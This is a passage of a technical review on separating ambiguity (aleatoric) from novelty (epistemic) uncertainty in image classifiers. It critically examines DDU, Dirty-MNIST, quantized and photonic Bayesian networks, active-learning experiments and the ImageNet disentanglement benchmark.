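|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.179 | 5.300 |
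| Labels and density together, as in DDU | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Density only | Not applicable | 4.707 |

The joint fit loses little accuracy in density, but it is overconfident about labels. It assigned almost no entropy to a marked point that the label-only fit correctly treated as ambiguous. The same happened with a real network trained on CIFAR-10. Its softmax output and its Gaussians were almost equally accurate (95.97% and 95.88%), but the Gaussians had a higher calibration error (4.12%, compared with 2.23% for the softmax output).

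The mismatch comes from the simple shape of the density. Mukhoti and colleagues note that a very flexible density, with a narrow Gaussian around every training example, could in principle minimise both losses on the training data. The argument supports using two separate estimators with DDU's simple Gaussians, but it doesn't prove that every method needs two.

### Other explanations for DDU's success

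ResNet-18 has residual connections and spectral normalization, while LeNet and VGG-16 have neither, so the Dirty-MNIST test can't show which of the two prevents collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the two components separately in a later experiment on CIFAR-10, again with house numbers as the novel images. These are the AUROCs for feature density, averaged over 25 runs.

| Network | Without spectral normalization | With spectral normalization |
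|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.25% | 89.62% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 (has residual connections) | 96.08% | 97.86% |

Spectral normalization added less than 2 points to either network, while changing the network added about 7. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections account for most of the gain. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in size and accuracy. A fair test would remove the residual connections from one network and change nothing else.

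Using clothing as the novel class also makes the test easy. Shirts and bags fill much of the picture, whereas digits are thin strokes, so even a measure as crude as average brightness would probably separate many of them. Density's lead over entropy is much smaller when the two datasets are more alike. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the novel one, which has similar pictures but different classes, the same DDU network scored 91.3% with density and 90.0% with softmax entropy. On ImageNet, its AUROC for a set of deliberately difficult novel pictures was only 71% to 73%.

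The smaller lead has two possible causes, and the comparison can't separate them. CIFAR-100 is harder to tell from CIFAR-10 than clothing is from digits, which makes density less effective at detecting novelty. CIFAR-10 also contains few ambiguous images, which are the main source of error for entropy. A better test would combine many ambiguous familiar images with novel images that closely resemble them, such as handwritten letters.

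Near-perfect novelty detection also does not prove that density ignores ambiguity. If clear digits had a log density of 2,000, ambiguous digits 1,000 and clothing −500, the AUROC against clothing would be 100%, even though density would respond strongly to ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues show in histograms that the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlap, as DDU needs, but they did not measure the amount of overlap.

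A complete test would report both scores for every pair of image types.

| Images compared | Ideal AUROC of the ambiguity score | Ideal AUROC of the novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digits against clear digits | Close to 100% | About 50% |
| Clothing against clear digits | Depends on the definition of ambiguity | Close to 100% |
| Clothing against ambiguous digits | Depends on the definition of ambiguity | Close to 100% |

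The 50% entry is as important as the values near 100%, because it is the only one that shows that the novelty score does not change when ambiguity changes. The published Dirty-MNIST figures for density combine the last two rows and omit the first.

### Bayesian networks on limited hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers working on small processors and experimental chips used the same datasets to test Bayesian neural networks. These networks typically store a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. To classify an image, they draw random weights many times, and each draw acts like one member of an ensemble. The researchers scored ambiguity by the average entropy of the draws and novelty by the draws' mutual information, without using feature density.

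*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* evaluates the ambiguity score by its AUROC for separating MNIST from Ambiguous-MNIST, and the novelty score by its AUROC for separating both of these from Fashion-MNIST. This tests ambiguity directly instead of relying on calibration error, but the ambiguous digits are synthetic, which may inflate the result.

#### Full-precision results

A network's design greatly affects how well it detects novelty. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons to LeNet-5, a small network designed for images. Both learned their weight distributions by variational inference, a fast method that approximates the plausible values of each weight with a separate bell curve. They recognised ordinary digits about equally well, at 96.6% and 97.9%, but their novelty AUROCs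 were 75% and 93%.

Klein also trained the one-layer network with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws whole sets of weights. This method needs far more computation, and Klein found it too slow for LeNet-5. In the one-layer network, it raised the novelty AUROC from 75% to 99%, though accuracy was slightly lower, at 95.8%. Mutual information can therefore work well even in a very simple network if the draws represent the plausible weights faithfully.

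With both methods, the one-layer network also gave clothing a high ambiguity score, which Klein counts as an error. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* sets the same standard, under which clothing should have high mutual information and a softmax entropy close to zero. Neither definition of ambiguity discussed earlier requires clothing to have low entropy.

#### Replacing random draws with one calculation

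Drawing weights repeatedly is slow on a small processor. Klein's alternative, the probabilistic forward pass, sends a mean and a variance through the network in a single calculation. When a layer's output no longer follows a bell curve, the method approximates it with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. On embedded processors, the method was up to 10,000 times as fast as drawing weights. The two approaches compare as follows on Dirty-MNIST.

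| Network | Novelty AUROC, random draws | Novelty AUROC, single pass |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 98.6% | 96.6% |

Neither approach is consistently better, and the differences between them are no larger than those between training runs. The same two designs, again with random draws, scored 75% and 93% in Klein's earlier comparison, which used a longer training schedule. A gap of a few points between two methods on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

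The AUROCs also don't show how the bell-curve approximation distorts the scores. In an artificial case with strong disagreement, the approximation left predictive entropy at 1.609 nats but reduced mutual information by about 44%, from 0.109 to 0.061 nats. The other 0.048 nats were added to average entropy, so the method counted that disagreement as ambiguity. AUROC would not change if every value shrank by the same proportion. Klein's plots of the two scores do show the difference, because the approximation separates ambiguous digits from clothing less cleanly than random draws do.

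*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025), the article version of this work, extends the method to ResNet-18 and colour photographs, but not to ImageNet, because training a Bayesian network of this kind on 1.2 million images would take too many resources.

#### Fewer bits per number

Storing numbers with fewer bits saves memory and energy, but the numbers must be rounded more coarsely. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 3-bit number 8 and a 2-bit number 4. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* rounds the stored means and standard deviations, the randomly drawn weights, or both. The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and is trained with the rounding in place.

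| What is rounded | Bits | Digit accuracy | Ambiguity AUROC | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 97.55% | 97.01% | 84.70% |
| Stored distributions | 4 | 97.39% | 96.50% | 84.55% |
| Stored distributions | 3 | 96.51% | 94.14% | 93.12% |
| Drawn weights | 4 | 97.66% | 96.20% | 75.36% |
| Drawn weights | 3 | 97.26% | 95.91% | 77.93% |
| Drawn weights | 2 | 96.35% | 94.70% | 59.91% |
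| Both | 4 | 97.34% | 96.16% | 86.41% |
| Both | 3 | 96.80% | 94.94% | 74.66% |

The ambiguity score fell by less than 3 points in every setting shown, while the novelty score ranged from 60% to 93%. The novelty score depends on small differences between draws, which coarse rounding can distort, whereas the average entropy of the draws is more stable. Accuracy was a poor indicator of the damage. With 2-bit drawn weights, the network still classified 96% of the digits correctly, but its novelty score was not far above chance.

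*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* concludes that 4 bits largely preserve both kinds of uncertainty and that 3 bits do not. The results for rounding both the stored distributions and the drawn weights fit this conclusion, but the results for rounding only one of them are less consistent. Rounding only the drawn weights to 4 bits lowered novelty AUROC by 9 points, and rounding only the stored distributions to 3 bits raised it by 8. The paper reports no margins of error, and differences of this size may partly reflect chance in training.

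Rounding the stored distributions to 2 bits reduced the network's accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, whether or not the drawn weights were also rounded. Yet when both were rounded, the novelty AUROC was 93.34%, higher than at full precision. The researchers rightly crossed out this figure, but it is a useful warning about the benchmark, because a network that could no longer classify digits ranked clothing as more novel than digits almost as reliably as a good novelty detector would.

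At 7 bits, a network using ReLU, the standard activation function (the formula applied to each neuron's output), still separated clear digits from everything else but mixed ambiguous digits with clothing. A network using SoftPlus, a smoother function, kept the three groups apart. The test needs all three kinds of image because comparing only clear digits with clothing would have missed the problem with ReLU.

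#### Chips that compute with light

Borras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated chips that use the natural randomness of light to make the random draws. Adding the randomness to a network's weights generally gave better novelty detection than adding it to the outputs of its layers. One likely reason is that randomness in the weights enters at many more places, since their LeNet for Dirty-MNIST has about 61,700 random weights but only 6,500 random outputs.

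They also found a limit of about 4 bits, but theirs was for the precision of the values entering each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The criterion was a loss of less than 5% in novelty AUROC. This result does not show how many bits an ambiguity score needs.

The novel images are also less novel than they appear, because the researchers used them to choose the networks' settings, though never to train the networks. Settings that improved accuracy tended to worsen novelty detection, so the researchers chose the final settings by hand to balance the two. A detector tuned this way may do worse on a kind of novelty that nobody anticipated.

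Borras and colleagues describe digit recognition as relatively simple and use colour photographs to check that their conclusions hold on harder tasks. They could test only novelty on the photographs, because large datasets with controlled ambiguity are hard to build.

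## Choosing training examples from a pool full of ambiguous digits

The Fashion-MNIST test did not show how strongly a novelty score responds to ambiguity. Active learning tests this indirectly, because a program that confuses ambiguity with novelty will waste its labelling budget. The program starts with a few labelled images and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It scores the whole pool, sends the highest-scoring images to a human for labelling, retrains the network with the new labels added, and repeats this until the budget runs out.

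Researchers can then compare scores by the accuracy of the networks trained on the images each score selects. They need ordinary test labels for this, but they don't need to know how ambiguous or novel any image is. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) proposed the principle behind this design in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, conjecturing that an image's epistemic uncertainty is a better guide to its usefulness for training than its aleatoric uncertainty.

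### What a label can teach

Suppose the two networks in an ensemble are equally credible at first, and both give a digit with a half-closed loop even odds of being a 4 or a 9. Both will have predicted the human's label equally well, whichever it is, so the label doesn't help determine which network is more credible.

Now suppose that one network gives an image a 99% probability of being a 4 and the other gives it a 99% probability of being a 9. If the human answers 4, the credibility of the first network rises from 50% to 99%, and the entropy over the two networks falls from 0.693 to 0.056 nats. The difference, 0.637 nats, equals the mutual information calculated earlier for this pair of predictions.

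In general, mutual information is the amount by which one label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which network is right. Choosing images by mutual information is known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the useful label from the useless one.

### One clear digit for every 60 ambiguous ones

Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 random MNIST digits and added five images per round until they had 300. The pool contained 1,000 clear MNIST digits and 60,000 items from Ambiguous-MNIST, the artificial blends of real digits. After each round they retrained the network for 100 epochs and measured its accuracy on MNIST test digits. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a pool of clean MNIST digits.

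They compared softmax entropy, DDU's feature density and the two scores from an ensemble of three ResNet-18s. For the ambiguous pool they added three more scores:

- the feature density of VGG-16, which lacks the residual connections and spectral normalization that DDU relies on
- DUQ, the distance-based method described earlier
- SNGP, which replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain further from its training data.

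| Score used to choose images | Training images needed for 90% accuracy, clean pool | Result with the ambiguous pool |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 | Accuracy peaked at about 50% |
| Ensemble predictive entropy | 185 | Worse than DDU, by a growing margin |
| DDU feature density | 160 | 70% accuracy with 240 images |
| Ensemble mutual information | 155 | Did well, like DDU |
| VGG-16 density, SNGP, DUQ | Not tested | Much worse than DDU and mutual information |

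The comparison between the two ensemble scores is the most informative because they differ only in whether they include the members' average entropy, which represents ambiguity. Including it required 30 more labels in the clean pool. It did more harm in the ambiguous pool, and the harm increased as the training set grew.

Comparing softmax entropy with DDU is less clear-cut, because softmax entropy already needed 85 more images than DDU in the clean pool, where few digits were ambiguous. Softmax entropy may therefore have failed in the ambiguous pool partly because it is unreliable on unfamiliar images, but the drop to 50% is far too large for that to be the main cause.

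DDU probably selected many ambiguous digits, although fewer than softmax entropy did. It reached 70% accuracy with 240 images, while even the worst rule in the clean pool reached 90% with 245. If nearly all of DDU's images had been clear digits, its accuracy should have been close to 90% too. This suggests a weaker conclusion than that of Mukhoti and colleagues, who hold that feature density and mutual information capture only epistemic uncertainty and are therefore unaffected by ambiguous digits. Counting the clear digits that each score selected would show which conclusion is right.

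### Why ignoring ambiguity is not enough

Only one in 61 items in this pool is a clear digit. If a score had the same distribution for clear and ambiguous digits, about five of the 280 selected images would be clear. To do well here, a score must therefore rank clear digits ahead of ambiguous ones. In the previous section, by contrast, the ideal novelty score separated the two no better than chance.

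It makes sense for an epistemic score to develop this preference, because once the network has learned from some ambiguous shapes, similar ones are no longer unfamiliar and it learns little from their labels. But the way the pool was built may also have contributed.

Mutual information had an advantage from the start, because Dirty-MNIST's creators had kept only blends with low mutual information.

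Feature density may have had its own advantage. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) found that ambiguous digits tend to have higher density than clear ones in networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, possibly because the blended images look more alike than real handwriting does. DDU picks the images with the lowest density, so it would favour clear digits even if density were sensitive to ambiguity, provided that ambiguity raised it.

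They also measured novelty detection separately for clear and ambiguous digits, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues pooled the two. The novel images were clothing, Japanese characters and letters from many alphabets. Each AUROC is an average over ten runs.

| Score | Novel images against clear digits | Novel images against ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 97.7% | 76.1% |
| Mutual information, five networks | 99.0% | 93.9% |
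| DDU feature density | 99.8% | 99.96% |

Softmax entropy fails mainly on ambiguous digits, as expected if it does not separate ambiguity from novelty. Mutual information has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Steger and colleagues then repeated the active-learning experiment with the same 1:60 pool, averaging over five runs. DDU again performed about as well as a deep ensemble. Their own ensemble, which needs less compute because its ten output layers share the rest of the network, did too, and selecting examples by its mutual information worked better than selecting them by softmax entropy. The main result is therefore not due to chance in a single training run, but any flaw in the images would affect both experiments.

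One possible flaw is duplication in the pool, since the released dataset contains ten copies of each ambiguous image. The copies get almost the same score, so the five highest-scoring items in a round may all be the same image. If their labels conflict, the image's softmax entropy stays high after retraining, and the program may select the other five copies in the next round. Feature density and mutual information are less affected, because an image should no longer score as novel once its copies are in the training set. If Mukhoti and colleagues used the pool in this form, the copies made entropy look worse than it would in a pool of 60,000 different images.

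The dataset's creators write in its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, that they deliberately included relatively few clear digits and that this benefits scores that can pick them out. They also advise starting from clear digits, as the experiment did.

The clean control doesn't remove these problems, because it changes the ratio, the synthetic images and the copies at once. A closer control would keep the 1,000 MNIST digits and replace the ambiguous items with 6,000 clear synthetic digits, each copied ten times. If softmax entropy still did badly, ambiguity would not be the reason.

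### Pools with natural ambiguity

Paplhám and colleagues ran active learning on seven collections of real images that several people had labelled, so the pools contained natural ambiguity. They usually started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds. In one test they chose the images whose labels were most evenly split, the same mistake they would make by choosing images with a perfect ambiguity score.

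In one version of the test, each chosen image came with the single label most annotators had given it, and in the other, it came with the full distribution of their votes. The figures are test accuracies averaged over the eight rounds.

| Collection | One label: random choice | One label: most ambiguous first | All votes: random choice | All votes: most ambiguous first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3% | 58.1% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
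| MiceBone | 77.1% | 76.5% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 46.0% | 56.8% | 52.5% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 80.0% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2% | 72.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Treeversity#6 | 76.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 77.6% | 85.3% | 84.2% |

With one label per image, choosing the most ambiguous images was worse than choosing at random in all seven collections, usually by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is the best evidence that ambiguous images waste a labelling budget, because it does not rely on synthetic images or an imperfect score.

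Training on all the votes instead of a single label reduced the loss to less than 2 points for Plankton, Turkey and both tree collections, so much of their loss came from omitting the ambiguity from the labels. For Benthic and Pig the loss hardly changed, so their ambiguous images seem to be of little use for training even when the labels include every vote.

Ordinary entropy did much better in these pools than in the 1:60 pool. For four of the collections, Paplhám and colleagues also tried nine standard scores with one label per image, including the entropy of the network's prediction. All nine beat random choice on MiceBone, Plankton and Turkey. Only three did on Pig, where ambiguity accounted for about 56% of the trained networks' loss, compared with 33% to 45% on the other collections. Four collections are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that entropy is safe to use when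 ambiguity is moderate and harmful when ambiguity dominates.

### Informative images and foreign ones

A score's success in active learning doesn't show that it detects novel images well, or vice versa. A good image to label is one whose label improves the network's predictions for many other images. A shoe in a pool of digits is very novel, but labelling it wouldn't help the network recognize digits.

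*Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) tests this reverse case with a pool that contains equal numbers of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST pictures. Choosing by mutual information took 307 labels to reach 96% accuracy, 28% more than the 240 needed by a rival method, DIAL. In a pool of digits alone, mutual information still took 24% more labels than DIAL to reach 95% accuracy (209 against 169), so the Fashion-MNIST pictures account for little of the difference between the two methods.

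DDU shows the difference between the tasks more clearly. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10, which has few ambiguous images. DDU was the best at detecting images from very different datasets but came 13th at active learning. Its accuracy, averaged over nine rounds of 1,000 new labels each, was 67.3%. Choosing images by the DDU networks' softmax entropy instead of their density raised the average to 73.3%. Random choice gave 77.6%, but with a plain network, so that figure is not directly comparable.

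This conflicts with Mukhoti and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, in which DDU clearly beat softmax entropy and performed about as well as ensembles. They added 500 images at a time, up to 20,000, while Paplhám and colleagues stopped at 10,000. Larger batches may hurt selection by density in particular, because the 1,000 least typical images in a pool can include many unusual ones that resemble nothing else. DDU's success with the 1:60 pool does not carry over to every pool.

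The best measure of disagreement may also depend on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that measures based on log loss, such as mutual information, detected novel images most reliably. For active learning, a measure based on zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top answer is right, consistently did better.

Suppose one network gives an image a 60% probability of being a 4, another gives it 95%, and both assign the rest to 9. The mutual information is about 0.10 nats, but the zero-one measure is zero because both networks already predict 4. A label might correct their probabilities, but both networks already choose the more likely digit without it.

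## How strongly aleatoric and epistemic estimates correlate on ImageNet

Methods that work on small grey digits may not work on the photographs that most classifiers handle. ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual large-scale test. Mucsányi and colleagues used it for the first benchmark of disentanglement, the separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They argued that earlier work on disentanglement was mainly theoretical and backed only by small experiments, while the large benchmarks tested one kind of uncertainty at a time.

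### The set-up of the benchmark

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods to run them all on the same network design. For ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 50 epochs with each method. An ordinary network trained this way classified 78.5% of the test images correctly. They tuned each method's settings on validation images, then repeated the training with five random seeds. DUQ needed too much memory and was unstable, so the ImageNet results cover the other 18 methods.

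The benchmark's 13 tasks include detecting corrupted images, matching the disagreement of human annotators, predicting the network's own mistakes and refusing to classify the most uncertain images. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated everything on CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks trained from scratch. On nine of the 13 tasks, the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5, so a method that does well on CIFAR-10's small images may do badly on ImageNet's larger ones.

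### Which methods can be decomposed

Twelve of the 19 methods are distributional, meaning they give an image many possible sets of class probabilities instead of one. A deep ensemble, for example, does this with several networks.

| Source of the variation | Methods |
|---|---|
| Several networks, or several output layers on one network | Deep ensemble, shallow ensemble |
| Switching off random parts of the network on each run | MC Dropout, HetClassNN |
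| A bell curve over the weights, fitted to a trained network | Laplace approximation, SWAG |
| A Gaussian process as the last layer | SNGP, GP |
| Random noise whose size the network predicts for each image | HET, HET-XL |
| A Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) that the network outputs directly | EDL, PostNet |

The entropy decomposition requires this variation. If a method gives only one set of probabilities for each image, the average entropy equals the predictive entropy, so mutual information is always zero. The decomposition therefore can't be used with the other seven methods, including DDU, which calculates its two scores separately.

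The decomposition suits some of the twelve methods better than others. Disagreement between ensemble members is a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty. HET and HET-XL, however, learn how much noise to add to each image's outputs or features, and this noise is meant to represent unreliable labels. Disagreement between their noisy predictions should increase with ambiguity, so a high correlation would be least surprising for these two.

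### Correlations of 0.78 and above

On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 between average entropy and mutual information for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, the preprint reports a correlation of at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The proceedings version gives 0.88 instead, and later papers usually quote that figure.

For the deep ensemble on ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other. *Position* (2025), which reprints the plot, calls them nearly perfectly correlated.

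The shallow ensemble had the lowest correlation on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 this probably doesn't show that it separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Its output layers share the rest of the network and make nearly identical predictions. In a run on the full CIFAR-10 training set, its mutual information averaged 0.000 nats to three decimal places, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. With differences this small, the ranking of images may mostly reflect noise, which would itself lower the correlation.

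Mucsányi and colleagues found similar correlations with the Bregman decomposition, which splits a model's expected loss into the unavoidable loss from ambiguous labels, the spread of the predictions around a central one, and the distance of that central prediction from the true label probabilities. The first term requires the true label probabilities, which a working system does not have, so they estimated it by the average entropy of the predictions. This result is only a partly independent check, because both decompositions used the same aleatoric estimate and differed only in how they measured disagreement.

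### Two estimates from the same outputs

The entropy formula separates the two terms exactly, but they can still be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest the main problem is that both terms come from the same set of raw outputs.

An artificial example with two classes and two ensemble members shows how this can produce a correlation. The members' raw outputs always differ by 2 units of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities), and only the average confidence changes.

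| Probability of the first class from each member | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 73% and 27% | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| 95% and 73% | 0.387 | 0.050 |
| 99.3% and 95.3% | 0.116 | 0.009 |

The members' raw outputs differ by the same amount in all three rows, but mutual information falls by more than 90% because the softmax function compresses differences between confident predictions into a narrow range near 100%. Average entropy falls for the same reason, so the two estimates rank the images the same way. An ensemble whose members differed by the same amount on every image would have a rank correlation of 1 between the two estimates.

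In evidential networks such as EDL, the two estimates are even less able to vary independently. EDL outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and both estimates are calculated from those amounts. With ten classes and no evidence, the average entropy (aleatoric) is 1.93 nats and the mutual information (epistemic) is 0.37. Ten units of evidence for a single class reduce them to 1.49 and 0.19, and 90 units to 0.46 and 0.04. When nearly all the evidence favours one class, the amount of evidence for that class determines both estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9993 between them for EDL on CIFAR-10.

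The formula does not force the aleatoric and epistemic estimates to correlate positively. With *K* classes, they add up to at most ln *K*, which is 6.91 nats for ImageNet and 2.30 for CIFAR-10. If an ImageNet image has an average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) of 6.5 nats, its mutual information (the epistemic estimate) can be at most 0.41. A very high value of one estimate therefore limits the other, which pushes the correlation down. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) count this limit as a major flaw of the formula, since an image with the maximum aleatoric estimate always gets an epistemic estimate of zero.

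The cap of 2.30 nats matters little for most images in these tests, since the deep ensemble's two terms averaged 0.084 and 0.037 nats on CIFAR-10. The positive correlation comes from how the networks' predictions vary between images.

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can correlate strongly even when they come from different techniques. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a distinct method for each, partly in response to the benchmark. The correlations were still typically high, and the rank correlation reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network. Shared outputs may therefore explain only part of the correlation, and some of it may reflect a real relationship between the two kinds of uncertainty.

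### How much correlation is correct?

If ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, good estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be correlated, because a network should be less sure how to treat kinds of images it has rarely seen. Ambiguous images probably are rarer in ImageNet, since its creators tried to exclude them. Mucsányi and colleagues accept this point but argue that it explains only part of what they found.

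To estimate the unavoidable part of the correlation, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced each method's aleatoric estimate with the entropy of human annotators' labels for each image. They kept the method's own epistemic estimate from the Bregman decomposition. The rank correlation between label entropy and the epistemic estimate was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 maximum came from SWAG, whose own aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a correlation above 0.99. They conclude that correlations above 0.78 result from a flaw in the decomposition formulas, not from a property of ImageNet.

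This calculation assumes that annotators' votes accurately measure ambiguity and that the method's disagreement accurately measures epistemic uncertainty. Either assumption could be wrong. The 0.45 figure is too high if disagreement also responds to ambiguity, and too low if the votes are noisy.

Ties also lower the rank correlation. Images with unanimous votes all have a label entropy of zero, so they have no order for a score to match. If a fraction *t* of the images were tied in this way, the highest possible rank correlation with a score that has no ties would be about √(1 − *t*³), or 0.70 with 80% of the images tied.

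In the benchmark's own results, almost every method's best uncertainty score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the annotators' entropy. Even if a method's epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranked the images identically, replacing the aleatoric estimate with the annotators' entropy would lower the correlation to around 0.4, however strongly the true uncertainties were related. One would therefore expect a value of 0.45 from noisy labels alone, so it can't serve as an upper limit on the correct correlation.

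Mucsányi and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on this estimate. Two scores from different methods, one suited to each kind of uncertainty, had a correlation of just 0.15 on the same images, so not every pair of scores is highly correlated on ImageNet. However, errors in either score would also lower the correlation, so 0.15 is not necessarily closer to the truth than 0.78.

de Jong and colleagues reject the correlation test altogether. They present a theorem that if the true uncertainties are correlated within a dataset, valid estimates of them must be correlated too. On their view, a high correlation on a dataset like ImageNet is a sign of a well-calibrated model. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) summarises the consequence in the same way, describing the benchmark's result as consistent with well-calibrated models on such data.

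The theorem establishes that some correlation is correct, but not how much. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the expected correlation is

correlation of the estimates = correlation of the true uncertainties × *r<sub>a</sub>* × *r<sub>e</sub>*

where *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>e</sub>* are the correlations of each estimate with its own true value. If the true uncertainties had a correlation of 0.45 and each estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with its target, the estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.29. Independent errors always pull the figure below the true one. For the estimates to reach 0.95, either the true uncertainties must be almost inseparable on ImageNet or the two estimates must share their errors. The example with two ensemble members shows one way in which they could.

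The dispute therefore depends on the true correlation on ImageNet, which nobody has measured directly. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, computed the true correlation for models that predict a number instead of a class. They generated the numbers themselves, so they knew both true uncertainties. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that still fit the data, the average rank correlation between true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was 0.42.

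On those tasks, an ordinary neural ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, slightly lower than the correlation between the true uncertainties. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that by this definition the excess correlation is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested. But the result does not apply directly to ImageNet. Networks that predict numbers usually have one output for the prediction and another for the noise, so the two estimates do not have to come from the same outputs. The true correlation also depends on the noise the researchers chose to simulate.

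Pretraining may also help explain the ImageNet result. All the ImageNet networks started from the same pretrained weights, which may have left ensemble members too similar to disagree independently of their confidence. de Jong and colleagues found that aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost fully conflated in an ensemble fine-tuned from shared weights, and much less so in one trained from scratch. But pretraining can't be the whole cause, because the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and nearly all of them still had correlations of around 0.9 or higher.

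### Adding corrupted images

If the only problem were that ImageNet contains too little novelty, adding novel images should lower the correlation. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C, which corrupts ImageNet images with effects such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. They used the two mildest levels, where they considered the annotators' labels still valid. The second level reduced accuracy by 27%. At each level, they measured the correlation on corrupted images alone and on a mixture of clean and corrupted images.

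On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates generally became slightly less correlated as the corruption increased. On CIFAR-10, the added images didn't reduce the correlation, and the shallow ensemble's correlation, previously the lowest, rose.

A simplified calculation shows how large the fall could have been. Suppose that half of the images are novel, that every novel image gets a higher epistemic estimate than every familiar one, and that novelty doesn't affect the aleatoric estimates. The novel images then fill the top half of the epistemic ranking but are spread evenly over the aleatoric one. If the rank correlation within each half is 0.90, the correlation over all the images is 0.45. If the estimates separated novelty from ambiguity, their correlation would therefore drop clearly, even if it were strong on familiar images.

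However, the experiment was not a strong test of this. Mildly corrupted photographs of familiar classes are much less novel than clothing is to a digit classifier, so their epistemic uncertainty should overlap with that of clean images. Blur and noise can also make an image more ambiguous by hiding details that distinguish classes. Both effects would keep the correlation high even for good estimates. The results for corrupted images alone are even less informative, because raising every image's epistemic uncertainty by a similar amount does not change their order. Clear photographs of objects from classes outside ImageNet would raise novelty with less risk of raising ambiguity.

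### What high and low correlations can prove

Mucsányi and colleagues define disentanglement by four conditions. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates must each have a high rank correlation with the true uncertainty they are meant to measure and a low one with the other true uncertainty. They take a very high correlation between the two estimates to rule out disentanglement.

If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates have a correlation of *c*, and the aleatoric estimate has a correlation of *x* with true ambiguity, then the epistemic estimate's correlation with true ambiguity is at least *xc* − √((1 − *x*²)(1 − *c*²)). The table uses *x* = 0.8, which represents a good aleatoric estimate.

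| Correlation between the two estimates | Lowest possible correlation of the epistemic estimate with true ambiguity |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 |

Correlations of 0.78, the lowest in the benchmark, and 0.99 reflect quite different degrees of failure to separate the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. At 0.99, the epistemic estimate is bound to be a fairly good measure of ambiguity as well, but at 0.78 it could be a poor one.

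Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can have a correlation near 1 and still tell ambiguous images from novel ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 test images are clear and familiar, and both estimates rank them lowest and in the same order. Of the other ten, five are ambiguous and five are novel. The aleatoric estimate ranks the ambiguous images highest and the novel ones just below, and the epistemic estimate does the reverse. Each estimate separates the two groups with an AUROC of 100%, yet the rank correlation over all 100 images is 0.998. The correlation mostly reflects the 90 clear, familiar images, whose uncertainty is of little practical interest. Dirty-MNIST avoids this problem by including many ambiguous images.

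On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues tested each estimate on the other's task. Average entropy, the aleatoric estimate, was almost always better than mutual information, the epistemic estimate, at detecting corrupted images. Mutual information did notably well at predicting annotators' disagreement. These results are more direct evidence than the correlation for their conclusion that the two estimates do not specialise as intended.

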